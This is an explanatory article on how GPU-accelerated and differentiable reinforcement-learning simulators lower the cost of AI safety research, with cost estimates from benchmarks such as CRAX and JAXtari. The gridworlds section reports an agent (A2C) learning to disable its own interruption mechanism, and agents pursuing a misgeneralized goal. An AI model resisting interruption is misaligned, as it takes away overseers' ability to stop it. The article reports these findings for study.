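# How Differentiable and Accelerated Simulators Change the Economics of Safety Research

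## What accelerated and differentiable simulators are

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error inside another program, called the environment or simulator, which computes the result of each action. An accelerated simulator runs on a graphics processor (GPU) or a similar chip, usually in thousands of copies at once. A differentiable simulator lets a computer automatically calculate derivatives, which measure how much the outcome would change if some number inside the agent or the environment changed slightly. Some simulators have both properties, but many have only one. People easily confuse the two, partly because the same software library often supplies both.

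AI safety researchers use such simulators to train small agents and study how they fail. A small agent is an imperfect stand-in for a large one, but a researcher can train it hundreds of times under varied conditions and count how often a failure appears. The number of runs a researcher can do depends on the cost of each one, and for most of the field's history, running the environment accounted for much of that cost.

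### The training loop and where the time went

In a simple environment, an agent starts in the top left corner of a five-by-five grid, with a goal in the bottom right. At each step, the environment gives the agent an observation, such as the positions of the agent and the goal. The agent chooses one of four moves, and the environment returns the new position and a reward of 1 if the agent has reached the goal or 0 otherwise. This repeats until the agent reaches the goal or runs out of time, and then the environment resets. The agent's rule for choosing moves is its policy, usually a neural network, and training adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward.

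Hessel, Kroiss and colleagues (2021) point out in *Podracer architectures for scalable Reinforcement Learning* that a reward scores only what the agent did, not which moves would have been better, and that it may arrive long after the move that earned it. The agent has to work out by trial and error which moves are better and which ones earned the reward, and this takes a great deal of data. Pignatelli, Lange and colleagues (2024), in *NAVIX*, put the usual requirement at ten million to a billion steps, sometimes more.

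For years the two halves of this loop ran on different hardware. The environment ran as ordinary code on the central processor (CPU), which handles long chains of varied instructions well. The network ran on a GPU, which does the same arithmetic on thousands of numbers at once. At every step, observations and rewards therefore had to go to the GPU and the chosen actions had to come back. In the gridworld a move takes only a couple of additions, so these transfers can easily take longer than the simulation.

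Moving only the physics to the GPU does not solve this problem. *Isaac Gym* (Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier NVIDIA system that did so. After each step, the physical state went back to the CPU, which computed observations and rewards and sent them to the GPU for the policy. The policy's actions then went to the CPU to be converted into physical inputs, which went back to the GPU. *Jaxnasium* (Ponse, Plaat and Moerland, 2026) says that rewriting the environment in a faster language has the same weakness, because the data still has to move between the CPU and GPU.

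CPUs also limited how many copies of an environment could run at once. With one environment per thread, a 64-core CPU runs at most 128, and researchers who wanted more needed a cluster. One project that taught a robot to solve a Rubik's cube used almost 30,000 CPU cores.

### An environment that lives on the GPU

A GPU-native environment runs the whole loop on one chip. Many of the environments safety researchers use this way rely on JAX, a Python library for numerical computing.

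The programmer first writes the step as a pure function, which always gives the same outputs for the same inputs and changes nothing else. An ordinary gridworld program stores the agent's position and overwrites it, while the pure version takes the position and the move as inputs and returns a new position and a reward. Hessel and colleagues' Anakin design requires only two such functions, one that creates the initial state and one that maps a state and an action to the next state and reward. The caller also has to supply any randomness as an input, by passing in a random key that always produces the same random numbers.

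JAX then compiles the function. It calls the function once with "tracers", stand-ins that carry an array's shape and number type but no values (JAX, *Key concepts*). It records the sequence of operations and passes the record to a compiler, which turns it into a program for the GPU. Because JAX records the operations before any real values exist, arrays must have fixed sizes. *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments* (2026) gives the example of a card game, where a fixed-length array replaces the growing list of cards in a hand. The program also cannot branch freely on the values it computes. To apply the rule "if there is a wall, stay put", it computes the new cell, keeps the old cell, and selects one of the two with a true-or-false value.

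A single grid would leave a GPU almost idle. JAX's vmap transformation converts the step for one grid into a step for a batch. Instead of two numbers for one agent's position, the batch has a table with, say, 4,096 rows and two columns, and one operation moves every agent. *Craftax* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) used up to 4,096 copies of a much richer world, a survival game with crafting and combat. Another transformation, scan, puts the loop over time inside the compiled program, so the GPU runs whole episodes without waiting for the CPU. Batching seems to matter most, at least for grids. Pignatelli and colleagues found that it contributed more than anything else to the speed of NAVIX, their JAX version of MiniGrid, a popular gridworld suite.

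The network and the rule that updates its weights are also functions of arrays, so JAX can compile the entire training run into one function that takes a seed (the number that fixes the run's random choices) and returns a trained policy. JAX can map that function over many seeds just as it maps a step over many grids. Pignatelli and colleagues used this approach to train 2,048 agents in parallel on one chip in under fifty seconds. Each agent trained on sixteen copies of an empty grid using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard training algorithm.

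The runs in a batch can differ in their environment's settings as well as in their seeds. *Reinforcement Learning Environments in JAX*, the guide to gymnax, a library of small environments, has code for mapping over these settings, so a researcher could train under many values of a penalty at once. All the runs in a batch must have arrays of the same shape, so agents with networks of different sizes need separate batches or padding. The batch must also fit in the chip's memory, which is why the method suits small agents.

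### Derivatives through a rollout

JAX has a further transformation, grad, which turns a function into a new function that computes its derivative. The technique is automatic differentiation, and a cart on a track shows how it works. Each step lasts a tenth of a second. A push *a* changes the velocity *v*, and the velocity changes the position *x*:

v′ = v + 0.1a

x′ = x + 0.1v′

Suppose the policy pushes once, at the first step, and then lets the cart coast. One extra unit of push adds 0.1 to the velocity, so the cart travels an extra 0.01 at every step. After 100 steps, the derivative of the position with respect to the push is 1.

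A computer can do this bookkeeping for any rollout, that is, any played-out sequence of steps, provided each operation has a derivative. It multiplies these local derivatives along every path by which an input affects the outcome, and adds up the paths. Write *f* for the environment's step, π for the policy and θ for its weights, so that the next state is f(s, a) with a = π(s, θ). The effect of the weights on the state then builds up from step to step:

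ds′/dθ = (∂f/∂s + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂s) · ds/dθ + ∂f/∂a · ∂π/∂θ

The first term carries forward the effect the weights had on earlier states. The second adds their effect on the current action. The computer usually works backwards from the total reward, which gives the derivative for every weight in a single pass. Estimating the derivatives by changing one weight at a time would take a new rollout for each weight, and even a small network has thousands. The same pass can also give derivatives with respect to parameters of the environment, such as the friction of the track or the cart's starting point.

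Ordinary reinforcement learning uses automatic differentiation too, but only inside the network. It treats the environment as a black box, samples outcomes, and makes the actions that preceded high rewards more likely. Researchers call a gradient estimate zeroth-order if it uses only sampled outcomes and first-order if it differentiates through the simulator.

### Fast and differentiable are separate properties

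The same procedure gives no useful derivative on the five-by-five grid. Suppose the network scores each move and the agent takes the highest-scoring one, with "right" at 1.20 and "down" at 0.70. If the score for "down" rises by 0.01, the agent still goes right and collects the same reward, so the derivative is zero. Once that score passes 1.20, the agent goes down instead. The outcome jumps at that point and has no derivative there. Softjax, a library of smooth substitutes for such operations, describes these gradients as "either zero or undefined at discontinuities". One such operation blocks the gradient along any path through it because, as *Why Autograd Needs Floats, Not Ints* explains, a single zero in the chain makes the whole product zero.

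Ordinary reinforcement learning can still train an agent on the grid, because it only requires the average reward over many rollouts to change gradually with the weights. This happens when the agent picks its moves at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores.

A simulator described as "differentiable" may therefore not provide useful derivatives. Pignatelli and colleagues apply the word to every NAVIX environment, and JAX may accept the code, but the derivative of a jump between cells carries no information about which move is better. gymnax offers derivatives more selectively. In version 1.0.1, from 2026, derivatives of the next state are off by default, and users can switch them on for five tasks with continuous actions, such as swinging up a pendulum. They cannot be switched on for CartPole, in which the agent balances a pole by pushing a cart left or right, because the choice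 between two pushes is not smooth, even though the physics is smooth enough. Even in the pendulum task, clipping is not smooth, and when an episode ends and the environment resets automatically, the state it returns belongs to the next episode and carries no derivative from the last action.

A physics engine can be accelerated, differentiable, or both. Freeman, Frey and colleagues (2021), in *Brax*, built one in JAX that is both. GradSim is differentiable but cannot run copies in parallel, according to *A Review of Differentiable Simulators* (2024). Isaac Gym can run copies in parallel but is not differentiable. Its core is written in C++ and CUDA, NVIDIA's language for programming GPUs, and the training code reads the results from the engine's memory as arrays in PyTorch, a machine-learning library. PyTorch can differentiate only through operations it has recorded, and it does not record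 the engine's physics calculations.

A simulator that is both accelerated and differentiable may still produce derivatives that aren't useful. Freeman and colleagues released the Brax simulator with a method that trains a policy by differentiating through short trajectories. This method tended to get stuck in local minima and did not produce a walking gait, while ordinary reinforcement learning in the same simulator produced one within minutes.

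### What safety researchers train small agents for

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) introduced the first broad suite of tiny environments for studying safety problems. Its nine environments cover eight problems, and none is larger than ten cells by ten. In each one, the agent learns from a visible reward function, while a performance function hidden from the agent measures what the designers actually wanted, including safety.

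In the off-switch environment, for example, the direct route to the goal crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of freezing the agent for the rest of the episode. A button on a longer route disables the tile. Pressing it earns more reward, but the designers want an agent that does not resist interruption, so the hidden score does not favour pressing it. Leike, Krakovna and Orseau (2017), in *Specifying AI safety problems in simple environments*, report that of two then-leading algorithms, A2C learned to press the button and Rainbow took the direct route. The team trained each with 20 seeds and discarded the worst quarter of the runs because A2C was unstable. This makes the averages more stable, but it can also remove the failures a safety researcher is looking for.

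Leike and colleagues argue that an algorithm that misbehaves in such simple worlds is unlikely to be safe in complicated ones. Passing a gridworld test, however, is only weak evidence that an algorithm will be safe there.

Safe exploration was among the original eight problems. Its environment is a small island where a robot that breaks in water must reach a goal without entering the water, both during and after learning. Goal misgeneralization, which became a research topic later, occurs when an agent stays capable in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one. If the goal in the five-by-five grid is always in the bottom right corner during training, the agent may learn to go to the corner. If the goal then moves, the agent still walks efficiently to the corner. This differs from the suite's lava environment, where the agent loses its competence and walks straight into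 the lava when the lava shifts by one row.

Leike and colleagues left cooperation between agents out of *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) because they found multi-agent problems harder to specify as gridworlds. *JaxMARL* (2023) supplies multi-agent environments in JAX, including a version of Overcooked, in which agents share a kitchen. A single run provides little evidence about any of these problems. To learn whether a training method tends to produce corner-seekers, for example, researchers need to know how often they appear across seeds and training conditions, and mapping whole runs over both is an inexpensive way to measure this.

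### From Brax and Isaac Gym to the suites of 2026

The 2017 gridworlds ran on a game engine written in Python. The shift to GPUs sped up in 2021. In April, Hessel and colleagues at DeepMind described Anakin, which compiles the environment and agent into a single JAX program. Google's Brax followed in June, and Freeman and colleagues wrote that most physics engines at the time ran on CPUs and did not provide gradients. In August, NVIDIA's Isaac Gym also put simulation and training together on the GPU, but with a hand-built engine. It trained two to three orders of magnitude faster than the usual setups that split the work between CPU and GPU.

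Ponse and colleagues credit the spread of the JAX approach to PureJaxRL (2022), which reduced Anakin to short programs for a single chip. The number of environment suites also grew, with gymnax in 2022, then *Jumanji* (2023), which has 22 tasks, and JaxMARL. Matthews and colleagues wrote Craftax because existing benchmarks for open-ended learning were either too slow for most laboratories or too simple to be challenging. *Kinetix* (2024) added two-dimensional physics tasks because research on automatically generated levels had few environments other than gridworlds.

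NVIDIA's current GPU framework for robotics is *Isaac Lab* (2025). The company also develops Newton. *Ostrich* (2026), a paper on differentiating through stiff contact, cites Newton as a "high-performance differentiable physics simulator". *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists Brax, Nimble, Tiny Differentiable Simulator and NVIDIA's Warp among the differentiable engines.

By 2026, moving an experiment between suites had become a chore because there were so many, each with its own conventions. The Jaxnasium library gives eleven suites, with more than 300 environments, a single interface. Farr (2026) goes further in *Abstractions for Scaling Reinforcement Learning in JAX* with BOONTA, a library whose components train agents on CartPole and can also train Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, to play a number-guessing game through tool calls.

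## Working out what an experiment will cost

The makers of GPU-native suites usually advertise speed in steps per second. A researcher planning an experiment needs a figure in dollars and days, and the conversion is short:

cost of computing = runs × steps per run ÷ (training throughput × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

Training throughput is the total number of environment steps per second, across all the agents sharing the GPU, while they are learning. For example, 200 runs of 100 million steps each come to 20 billion steps. At 500,000 steps per second, they take 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours, and at $3 an hour for the GPU they cost about $33. Tuning, failed runs and staff time add to this, and for small agents they can cost more than the final runs.

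### What a GPU-hour costs

GPU rental prices change from month to month, so a budget should give the date of its price. In mid-October 2026, NVIDIA's H100, a common data-centre GPU, rented for $2.74 an hour on an index of actual rentals, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price that week was $3.53, across 36 listings. *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026) gives list prices of $2.73 for an H100 and $1.35 for the older A100 on 8 October. The calculations below use $2.74 for the H100 and $1.35 for the A100.

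A newer chip may be a worse buy. On 28 November a B200 cost $9.52 an hour to rent, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). That is about three and a half times the October price of an H100, although H100 prices also rose that week. At those prices, an experiment would have to run about three and a half times as fast on the B200 to cost the same, and a small agent may not use enough of the chip to get that speedup.

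### A worked example: the CRAX benchmark

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) is a GPU-native benchmark for safe reinforcement learning that runs on MJX, the JAX version of the MuJoCo physics engine. Simulated robots earn reward for a task, such as reaching a goal, and incur a separate safety cost for unsafe behaviour, such as entering a hazard. A policy counts as safe if its safety cost stays below 25 per episode.

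The older benchmark of this kind, Safety-Gymnasium, simulates mainly on the CPU. On the same machine, it levelled off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second. CRAX peaked at about 340,000 on a task with a humanoid body and about a million on two tasks with simpler bodies. Its peak speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium, depending on the task.

These speeds are for simulation alone. To measure training speed, Tomilin and colleagues timed PPO, the standard algorithm from the previous section, on a task in which a two-jointed arm reaches for a target. Training ran at 621,000 steps per second on one H100, so a run of 500 million steps took 13 minutes. At $2.74 an hour, the run costs about 60 cents.

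The paper also gives totals for its full evaluation, which it describes as algorithms × environments × difficulty levels × seeds. It includes enough detail to rebuild these totals. Eight algorithms (seven safe ones and plain PPO), eight tasks, three levels and ten seeds make 1,920 runs. At 500 million steps each, that is 960 billion steps.

| Quantity | Tomilin and colleagues' figure | Rebuilt figure |
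|---|---|---|
| Training runs | "hundreds" | 1,920 |
| Environment steps | "trillions" | 0.96 trillion |
| Time on one H100 | 2 weeks | 18 to 22 days |
| Time with Safety-Gymnasium | "close to a year" | 1.5 years at 20,000 steps per second, 10 years at 3,000 |

The 18-day estimate is based on every run going as fast as PPO on the arm task. But two of the eight tasks use the humanoid, which peaks at 340,000 steps per second for simulation alone. If both humanoid tasks run at that speed, the total rises to about 22 days. For all eight tasks to finish in two weeks, the other six would have to average 1.4 million steps per second, more than the highest speed the team reports for simulation alone.

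Assuming five seeds instead of ten would match most of the paper's figures better. It gives 960 runs, which would take about 11 days on the H100 and about nine months with Safety-Gymnasium at 20,000 steps per second. This is only a guess, because the main results use ten seeds. The "close to a year" may also be a cautious estimate, since it equals two weeks multiplied by 25, the smallest measured speed-up.

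The GPU version is still far cheaper to run, at about $920 for two weeks on an H100 or $1,400 for 22 days. But a planner who budgeted from the two-week figure could run out of money with a third of the runs unfinished.

The Safety-Gymnasium runs would take a year on one machine, but they are independent, so 25 machines could finish them in about two weeks. How much money CRAX saves therefore depends on the price of those machines, which would not each need an H100.

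### Amdahl's law

A faster environment shortens only the time a run spends on the environment. Suppose a run takes ten hours, nine for the environment and one for the agent's network. If the environment becomes ten times faster, the run takes 1.9 hours, which is 5.3 times faster overall. If it becomes a hundred times faster, the run takes 1.09 hours, which is 9.2 times faster. Speeding up the environment alone can't make the run more than ten times faster, because the network still takes an hour.

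This is Amdahl's law. If the environment takes a fraction *p* of the original time and becomes *s* times faster, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

If the environment takes a fraction p of an experiment's running time, a faster simulator can speed up the whole experiment by at most a factor of 1 ÷ (1 − p). This limit is 100 if the environment takes 99% of the time but only 2 if it takes half. When the agent is a large language model, the model usually takes most of the time, so the limit is low.

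A researcher can estimate *p* before changing anything. They time a short training run, then time the same number of steps in the environment without an agent, and divide the second time by the first. If the answer is 0.5, rewriting only the environment is unlikely to be worth weeks of work.

The law assumes that the rest of the run stays the same, but a fully GPU-native design improves the rest too. It removes the transfers between CPU and GPU, and it can train many agents side by side. Jackermeier, Cloete and Abate (2026) measured both effects in *JAXOLOTL*. Their suite trains agents to follow instructions written in a formal logic, such as "reach the red zone, then the green one, and never enter the blue one". They timed two algorithms in a navigation task on an ordinary desktop computer. Compared with the original code, training one agent was 34 times faster with the first algorithm and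 47 times faster with the second. Training ten agents was 102 and 220 times faster, respectively. In the better case, ten agents took 3.7 minutes instead of 13.4 hours.

### Why headline throughput overstates the savings

The same navigation environment, on its own, ran up to 5,010 times faster than the original. A planner who used that number in the cost formula would underestimate the bill by a factor of at least 20. Part of the speedup came from simpler physics, because Jackermeier and colleagues replaced a robot simulated in MuJoCo with a moving point.

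Headline figures usually come from tests like this one, in which the environment runs on random or ready-made actions and no agent learns. Such a test leaves out the time needed to choose actions with the network and to update its weights. It also leaves room in GPU memory for more copies of the environment than a training run could fit.

*JaxARC* (Aadam, Verma and Abdel-Mottaleb, 2026) reports one of the highest simulation speeds. Its environment, in which an agent solves puzzles by editing a coloured grid, reached 790 million steps per second on an H100 running about two million copies. The test excluded compile time and didn't include training an agent. If learning took one microsecond per step, training would run at just under a million steps per second, and an environment one-tenth as fast would slow it by only about 1%.

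Measured training times for Atari games show the gap between simulator speed and training speed. Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026), in *JAXtari*, rewrote more than 45 of the games in JAX. In the 15 they tested, the environments ran at a million steps per second or more, so 100 million steps would take less than two minutes. Training PPO from pixels for 100 million steps took an average of 32 minutes on an A100, or about 52,000 steps per second. The average fell to 8 minutes when the agent received a list of objects and their positions instead of an image. At $1.35 an hour, these runs cost about 72 and 18 cents. The environment seems to take at most about 5% of the time in the pixel runs, so speeding it up further would barely shorten them.

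#### Compile time

JAX compiles before the first step and again whenever array shapes change. If compiling takes a minute, it adds about 8% to a 13-minute run but more than doubles the length of a 50-second run. A sweep over network sizes recompiles for each size, while a batch of seeds compiles only once. The training times from Jackermeier and colleagues and from Delfosse and colleagues include compiling, so planners can use them directly.

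#### Memory and the number of copies

Delfosse and colleagues could run a million copies of Pong with no agent. For training, they used 2,048 copies with pixel observations and 8,192 with object lists, about the most that fit in the GPU's memory for most games. CPU simulators can also run out of memory, as Safety-Gymnasium did beyond 256 copies on the CRAX team's machine.

Adding copies can also change what the agent learns. *Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (Tao, Guo and colleagues, 2025) compared agents trained in a maze with 64 and with 256 copies, keeping the total number of steps the same. With more copies, each update to the network used more data, but there were fewer updates. Performance generally improved with more copies, though this may not hold elsewhere. A planner should therefore use the final experiment's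 number of copies both when measuring throughput and when choosing the number of steps. Otherwise the formula combines a speed from one experiment with a run length from another.

#### The choice of algorithm

PPO suits compiled training well because it alternates regularly between collecting a large batch of experience and learning from it. Soft actor-critic (SAC) is off-policy, meaning it stores past experience in a buffer and learns from it repeatedly. Reading and writing the buffer is harder to fit into a compiled program.

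Tomilin and colleagues compared SAC and PPO on the arm task. SAC ran at 206,000 steps per second and PPO at 621,000, so a SAC run took 41 minutes instead of 13 and cost about $1.85 instead of 60 cents. SAC also learned from each step 16 times on average, so some of the slowdown is probably due to extra learning rather than poor use of the chip, which was still busy 88% of the time. Memory was also a constraint, so the buffer held only the latest million of the 500 million steps.

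SAC often needs fewer steps than PPO, so a researcher could give it a smaller budget. The CRAX comparison gave both algorithms 500 million steps, so it does not show which one reaches a given score more cheaply.

### When a CPU is cheaper

A GPU is the cheaper choice only if it speeds up training by more than it raises the hourly price. If a CPU machine rents for 50 cents an hour, for example, an H100 at $2.74 has to train more than five and a half times as fast. A CPU that the laboratory already owns and isn't using is harder to beat.

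With few copies, a GPU is often slower than a CPU. Each operation on a GPU takes a fixed time to start, and this delay matters less as more copies share it. Jackermeier and colleagues' robot-arm task runs faster than the original CPU version only with 32 or more copies. Aadam and colleagues found the same threshold for their puzzles, with speedups of at most tenfold up to 256 copies. Safety-Gymnasium is also faster than CRAX when there are few copies. A CPU is therefore often better for debugging, watching a single agent and running a short pilot.

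Full-scale training can also lose most of the speed-up if a researcher keeps the settings of an older study. To compare their games with the original emulator, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO with the usual eight copies of a game, for 10 million steps per run. They report 180 GPU-hours for these learning curves. With fifteen games, two kinds of observation and three seeds, there were 90 runs, which averages two hours per run. If the total also includes the 45 comparison runs on the emulator, the average is 80 minutes. At the average speed for pixel observations with 2,048 copies, 10 million steps would take about three minutes.

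EnvPool and ALE-VectorEnv are fast C++ programs that run many Atari games at once on CPUs. In Delfosse and colleagues' tests on two 64-core CPUs, they reached up to 280,000 and 360,000 steps per second, respectively. At the higher speed, 100 million steps take under five minutes. Replacing this C++ code with the JAX version would save perhaps three minutes per run, plus the time spent on transfers to the GPU. That is a small saving, because training on pixels took 32 minutes even with the JAX version. Delfosse and colleagues report that equivalent training with the standard emulator takes many hours. An experiment that still uses that emulator would gain a lot from switching to either the C++ code or the JAX version, although the two large CPUs used for the C++ code also cost money.

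Compiling can also help without a GPU. On a laptop-class Apple chip, the older Python environment ran at 21,000 steps per second, while Aadam and colleagues' JAX version ran at 789,000, which may be fast enough for a small experiment.

### Tuning, failed runs and staff time

An experiment's cost includes development runs as well as the runs reported in the paper. Delfosse and colleagues are unusual in disclosing both. Their reported experiments took about 234 GPU-hours, but they estimate roughly 500 with development runs included. At $1.35 per GPU-hour, that raises the cost from about $320 to $675. This is only one project, but doubling the cost of the final runs seems a sensible first guess at the total.

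Tuning accounts for part of the difference. The tables in the CRAX paper show at least 585 tuning runs totalling 217 billion steps, which adds 23% to the main evaluation. The team used another 640 runs to find out how many seeds a reliable comparison needs.

A budget should also leave room for repeating the main experiment, because tuning often shows that this is necessary. Here, the tuning included PPO's clip setting, which limits how far one update can change the policy. Lowering it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the reward of three safe algorithms on a block-pushing task from between 25 and 34 to about 81, and put them ahead of the method that had been leading. The main results use 0.3. Repeating them at 0.1 for those three algorithms would take 720 runs, or about $440 if they ran as fast as the arm task.

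Staff time costs more than any of these. At an assumed $75 an hour, 12 hours of a researcher's work costs as much as the two weeks of H100 time in the CRAX example. A month-long rewrite therefore has to save a lot of computing to pay for itself. It makes more sense if several studies will use the environment, or if the old version is so slow that nobody would run the experiment.

### Whether researchers keep the savings

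Cheaper runs don't always reduce the total bill, because researchers may respond by doing more of them. Economists call this a rebound effect, and there are signs of one here.

CRAX provides the clearest evidence. Tomilin and colleagues write that they made the tasks they inherited from Safety-Gymnasium harder because faster simulation allowed far more training steps. One exception is a task in which a four-legged robot must run without breaking a speed limit, which they kept close enough to the original for a direct comparison. They trained on it for two million steps in both benchmarks, by which point the reward had levelled off in both. The standard CRAX run is 500 million steps, 250 times as long.

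That increase is larger than the speed-up. At Safety-Gymnasium's speeds, two million steps take between 2 and 11 minutes to simulate. On CRAX, 500 million steps take at least 8 minutes at the peak speed for this task, and training adds to that. So on this task, the standard run on the new benchmark may take about as long as the short run on the old one, though the comparison is a little unfair because two million steps might not be enough for the harder tasks.

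Faster simulation has let some researchers gather better evidence by running more seeds. CRAX and Jaxolotl use ten seeds for their main results, and Jackermeier and colleagues write that the computational demands of CPU environments had limited earlier evaluations to a few. Delfosse and colleagues used only three seeds. They propose using the extra speed for runs of 200 million, 500 million or a billion steps on games where rewards are rare, but note that in many other games the agent stops improving well before 100 million.

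All three papers introduce benchmarks, where there is a reason to show what long runs can do, so ordinary safety studies may spend their savings differently. The choice between longer runs and more runs matters more in safety research than in a contest for high scores. A researcher who wants to know how often a failure appears needs many trained agents, and longer training may add little once each agent is competent. A short pilot can show where the learning curve flattens, and the researcher can set the run length there before working out how many runs the budget allows. At JAXtari's average speed from pixels, about $1,080 pays for 150 agents trained for a billion steps each, or 1,500 agents trained for 100 million steps each.

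## Choosing an environment, or rewriting one to run on a GPU

A researcher should first choose an environment suited to the failure they want to study, and compare speeds afterwards. For example, to catch goal misgeneralization, as with the agent that learned to seek the corner instead of the goal, the researcher needs levels (concrete layouts) where the intended goal and the learned one call for different behaviour.

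### What the environment must contain

In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the wrong goal is also optimal for the intended one, so training there never discourages the wrong goal. A level is distinguishing if at least one policy that is optimal for the wrong goal earns an intended reward more than some chosen amount C below the best possible.

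The words "at least one" can mislead a level designer. In an open grid where the agent starts in the top left, every cell lies on some shortest path to the bottom right corner, so a corner-seeking agent may collect the goal by accident. If the agent starts in the centre and the goal is in the top left, no shortest path to the bottom right corner passes through the goal.

The researcher also needs to control how often the goals conflict. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when α, the share of training levels that distinguish the goals, is small enough, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal can still be close to optimal. In one of their mazes, the agent picks up keys and earns reward by opening chests. With three keys and ten chests, every key is useful, so an agent that pursues keys does as well as one that pursues open chests. With ten keys and three chests, the key-seeking agent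 wastes time on keys it cannot use. An earlier example uses CoinRun, a platform game whose coin is normally at the right-hand end. The project page *Goal Misgeneralization* presents a modified version in which researchers can choose where the coin may appear, in training and in testing.

A falling score on distinguishing levels does not show which goal the agent is pursuing. Delfosse and colleagues measure robustness in JAXtari, their JAX versions of Atari games. They subtract the score of random play from the agent's scores before and after modifying a game, then calculate the relative change. An agent whose score falls from 100 to 20 gets −0.8 if random play scores 0. It can get that number because it is confused or because it is efficiently pursuing the wrong thing, so the researcher also needs to count how often the unwanted behaviour occurs, such as the agent reaching the corner.

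The unwanted behaviour also has to be likely when an agent is trained only for reward. At the easiest setting of CRAX, the robot benchmark by Tomilin and colleagues, plain PPO, which ignores safety, still keeps its cost below the limit of 25 on two of the eight tasks. Its average cost is 20.2 when a humanoid has to move under a low ceiling and 15.0 when a two-legged walker has to avoid hazards on a path. These two tasks cannot show whether a safe algorithm prevents violations. A pilot run with an ordinary agent would reveal the problem before the main experiment.

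### What the available suites can express

Few of the many GPU-native suites focus on safety. Tomilin and colleagues list ten suites as fully GPU-accelerated, and only CRAX and SafeOR-Gym, which covers operations research, are safety-focused. For most other questions, the researcher has to add the wrong goal or the safety measure to a general-purpose suite.

#### Grid mazes

Grid mazes are the easiest option, and many are available. Of the 333 environments that Ponse and colleagues list in Jaxnasium, 85 are grid worlds from two suites, NAVIX and XLand-MiniGrid. NAVIX has walls, keys, doors, lava, balls and boxes, and users can write new reward and termination functions. *jaxgmg* provides JAX environments for studying goal misgeneralization, though its developer describes it as an unfinished research codebase with some parts untested.

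NAVIX also shows why a researcher should read a port's reward function. In the original MiniGrid, the reward for finishing shrinks with time, so an agent that finishes halfway to the time limit earns 0.55. Pignatelli and colleagues changed the default to 1 whenever the agent finishes, because standard theory assumes that rewards do not depend on the step count. NAVIX therefore penalizes a detour around lava less than MiniGrid does, and only by discounting later rewards. This could change how often agents take the risky route.

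#### Open-ended and multi-agent games

Craftax, the survival game, offers long tasks and randomly generated worlds, but agents are not yet good at it. *Multi-Agent Craftax* (Al Omari, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) reports that the best result at the time was 18% of the maximum reward. Craftax is therefore a poor environment for studying goal misgeneralization, which requires a competent agent.

The multi-agent versions of Craftax suit questions about cooperation. Craftax-MA can give agents shared or individual rewards. In Craftax-Coop, a miner, a forager and a warrior must trade to survive, and they can injure one another. In tests of three algorithms, MAPPO, a multi-agent form of PPO, produced the most trading but the lowest final reward. A researcher who used reward to measure cooperation would have ranked it last. Training three agents for 250 million steps took 52 minutes on one GPU.

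#### Arcade games

JAXtari is useful for studying which cues an agent relies on. A user can move the ladders in Kangaroo, penalize punching or turn a bonus into a penalty, often with a few lines of code. Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications also change the objective or the best strategy, so a lower score after such a change is not necessarily evidence that the agent relied on a shortcut.

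*OCTAX* (Radji, Michel and Piteau, 2025) presents a JAX emulator for CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s with 35 instructions. The emulator runs the original game files, so nobody has to rewrite a game's rules, but someone has to find where each game stores its score. Brix keeps it in register V5, while Pong packs both players' scores into V14. Changing a rule is also harder than in JAXtari, because it means editing the game's machine code.

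#### Robot control

CRAX is suited to studying whether agents stay within a safety limit. Its safety cost can come from hazards, speed, height, forbidden contacts or leaving an area, and the researcher can change the total allowed. Its physics engine, MJX, lacks some collision types that the CPU version of MuJoCo has, which rules out some scenarios.

#### Leaving the environment on the CPU

If none of these fits, the researcher can keep an existing CPU environment and put only the training on the GPU. Jaxnasium has a wrapper for this. In tests on six simple environments, Ponse and colleagues found that the wrapper was at least as fast as training programs designed for CPU environments. Using it takes far less work than porting the environment, but the CPU bottleneck remains.

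### What a GPU version demands of the code

The keys-and-chests maze shows what a port involves. An ordinary program might keep the keys in a list and delete each one as the agent picks it up. JAX needs arrays of fixed size, so the port reserves ten rows for key positions in every level, plus ten true-or-false values that record which keys are present. A level with three keys leaves seven rows unused. Picking up a key then takes three lines:

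```
here = key_present & (key_pos == agent_pos).all(axis=1)
key_present = key_present & ~here
keys_held = keys_held + here.sum()
```

The first line compares the agent's position with all ten rows and keeps only the matches whose key is present. The other two lines remove that key and add it to the agent's total.

Small mistakes here can change the experiment without causing an error message. If the unused rows contain the position (0, 0) and the programmer forgets to check `key_present` in the first line, an agent that walks into the top left corner of a three-key level picks up seven keys that do not exist. Marking unused rows with −1 is safer, but in JAX an index of −1 means the last element, so the drawing code may put a nonexistent key in the bottom right corner. Since the number of keys determines whether a level is distinguishing, either bug could spoil the results.

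The function must also have no side effects. If a programmer adds a line that appends each wasted key to a Python list, the line runs when JAX traces the function, not at each step of the compiled program. The count of unwanted behaviour therefore has to be part of the state or the output. Separate random draws also need separate JAX random keys. If the code uses the same random key to place the keys and the chests, it may put them all in the same cells.

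Conditional statements are the third difficulty. A batched program computes both branches for every copy, because different copies may need different ones. This adds little computation for the wall rule but can add a lot for a reset. Suppose a step takes one unit of time, building a new maze takes 50, and episodes last 100 steps. An ordinary program builds a maze once per episode, so it averages 1.5 units per step. A simple batched version builds a maze for every copy at every step and discards nearly all of them, so it takes 51 units per step. A common remedy is to build a large set of mazes beforehand and pick one at each reset.

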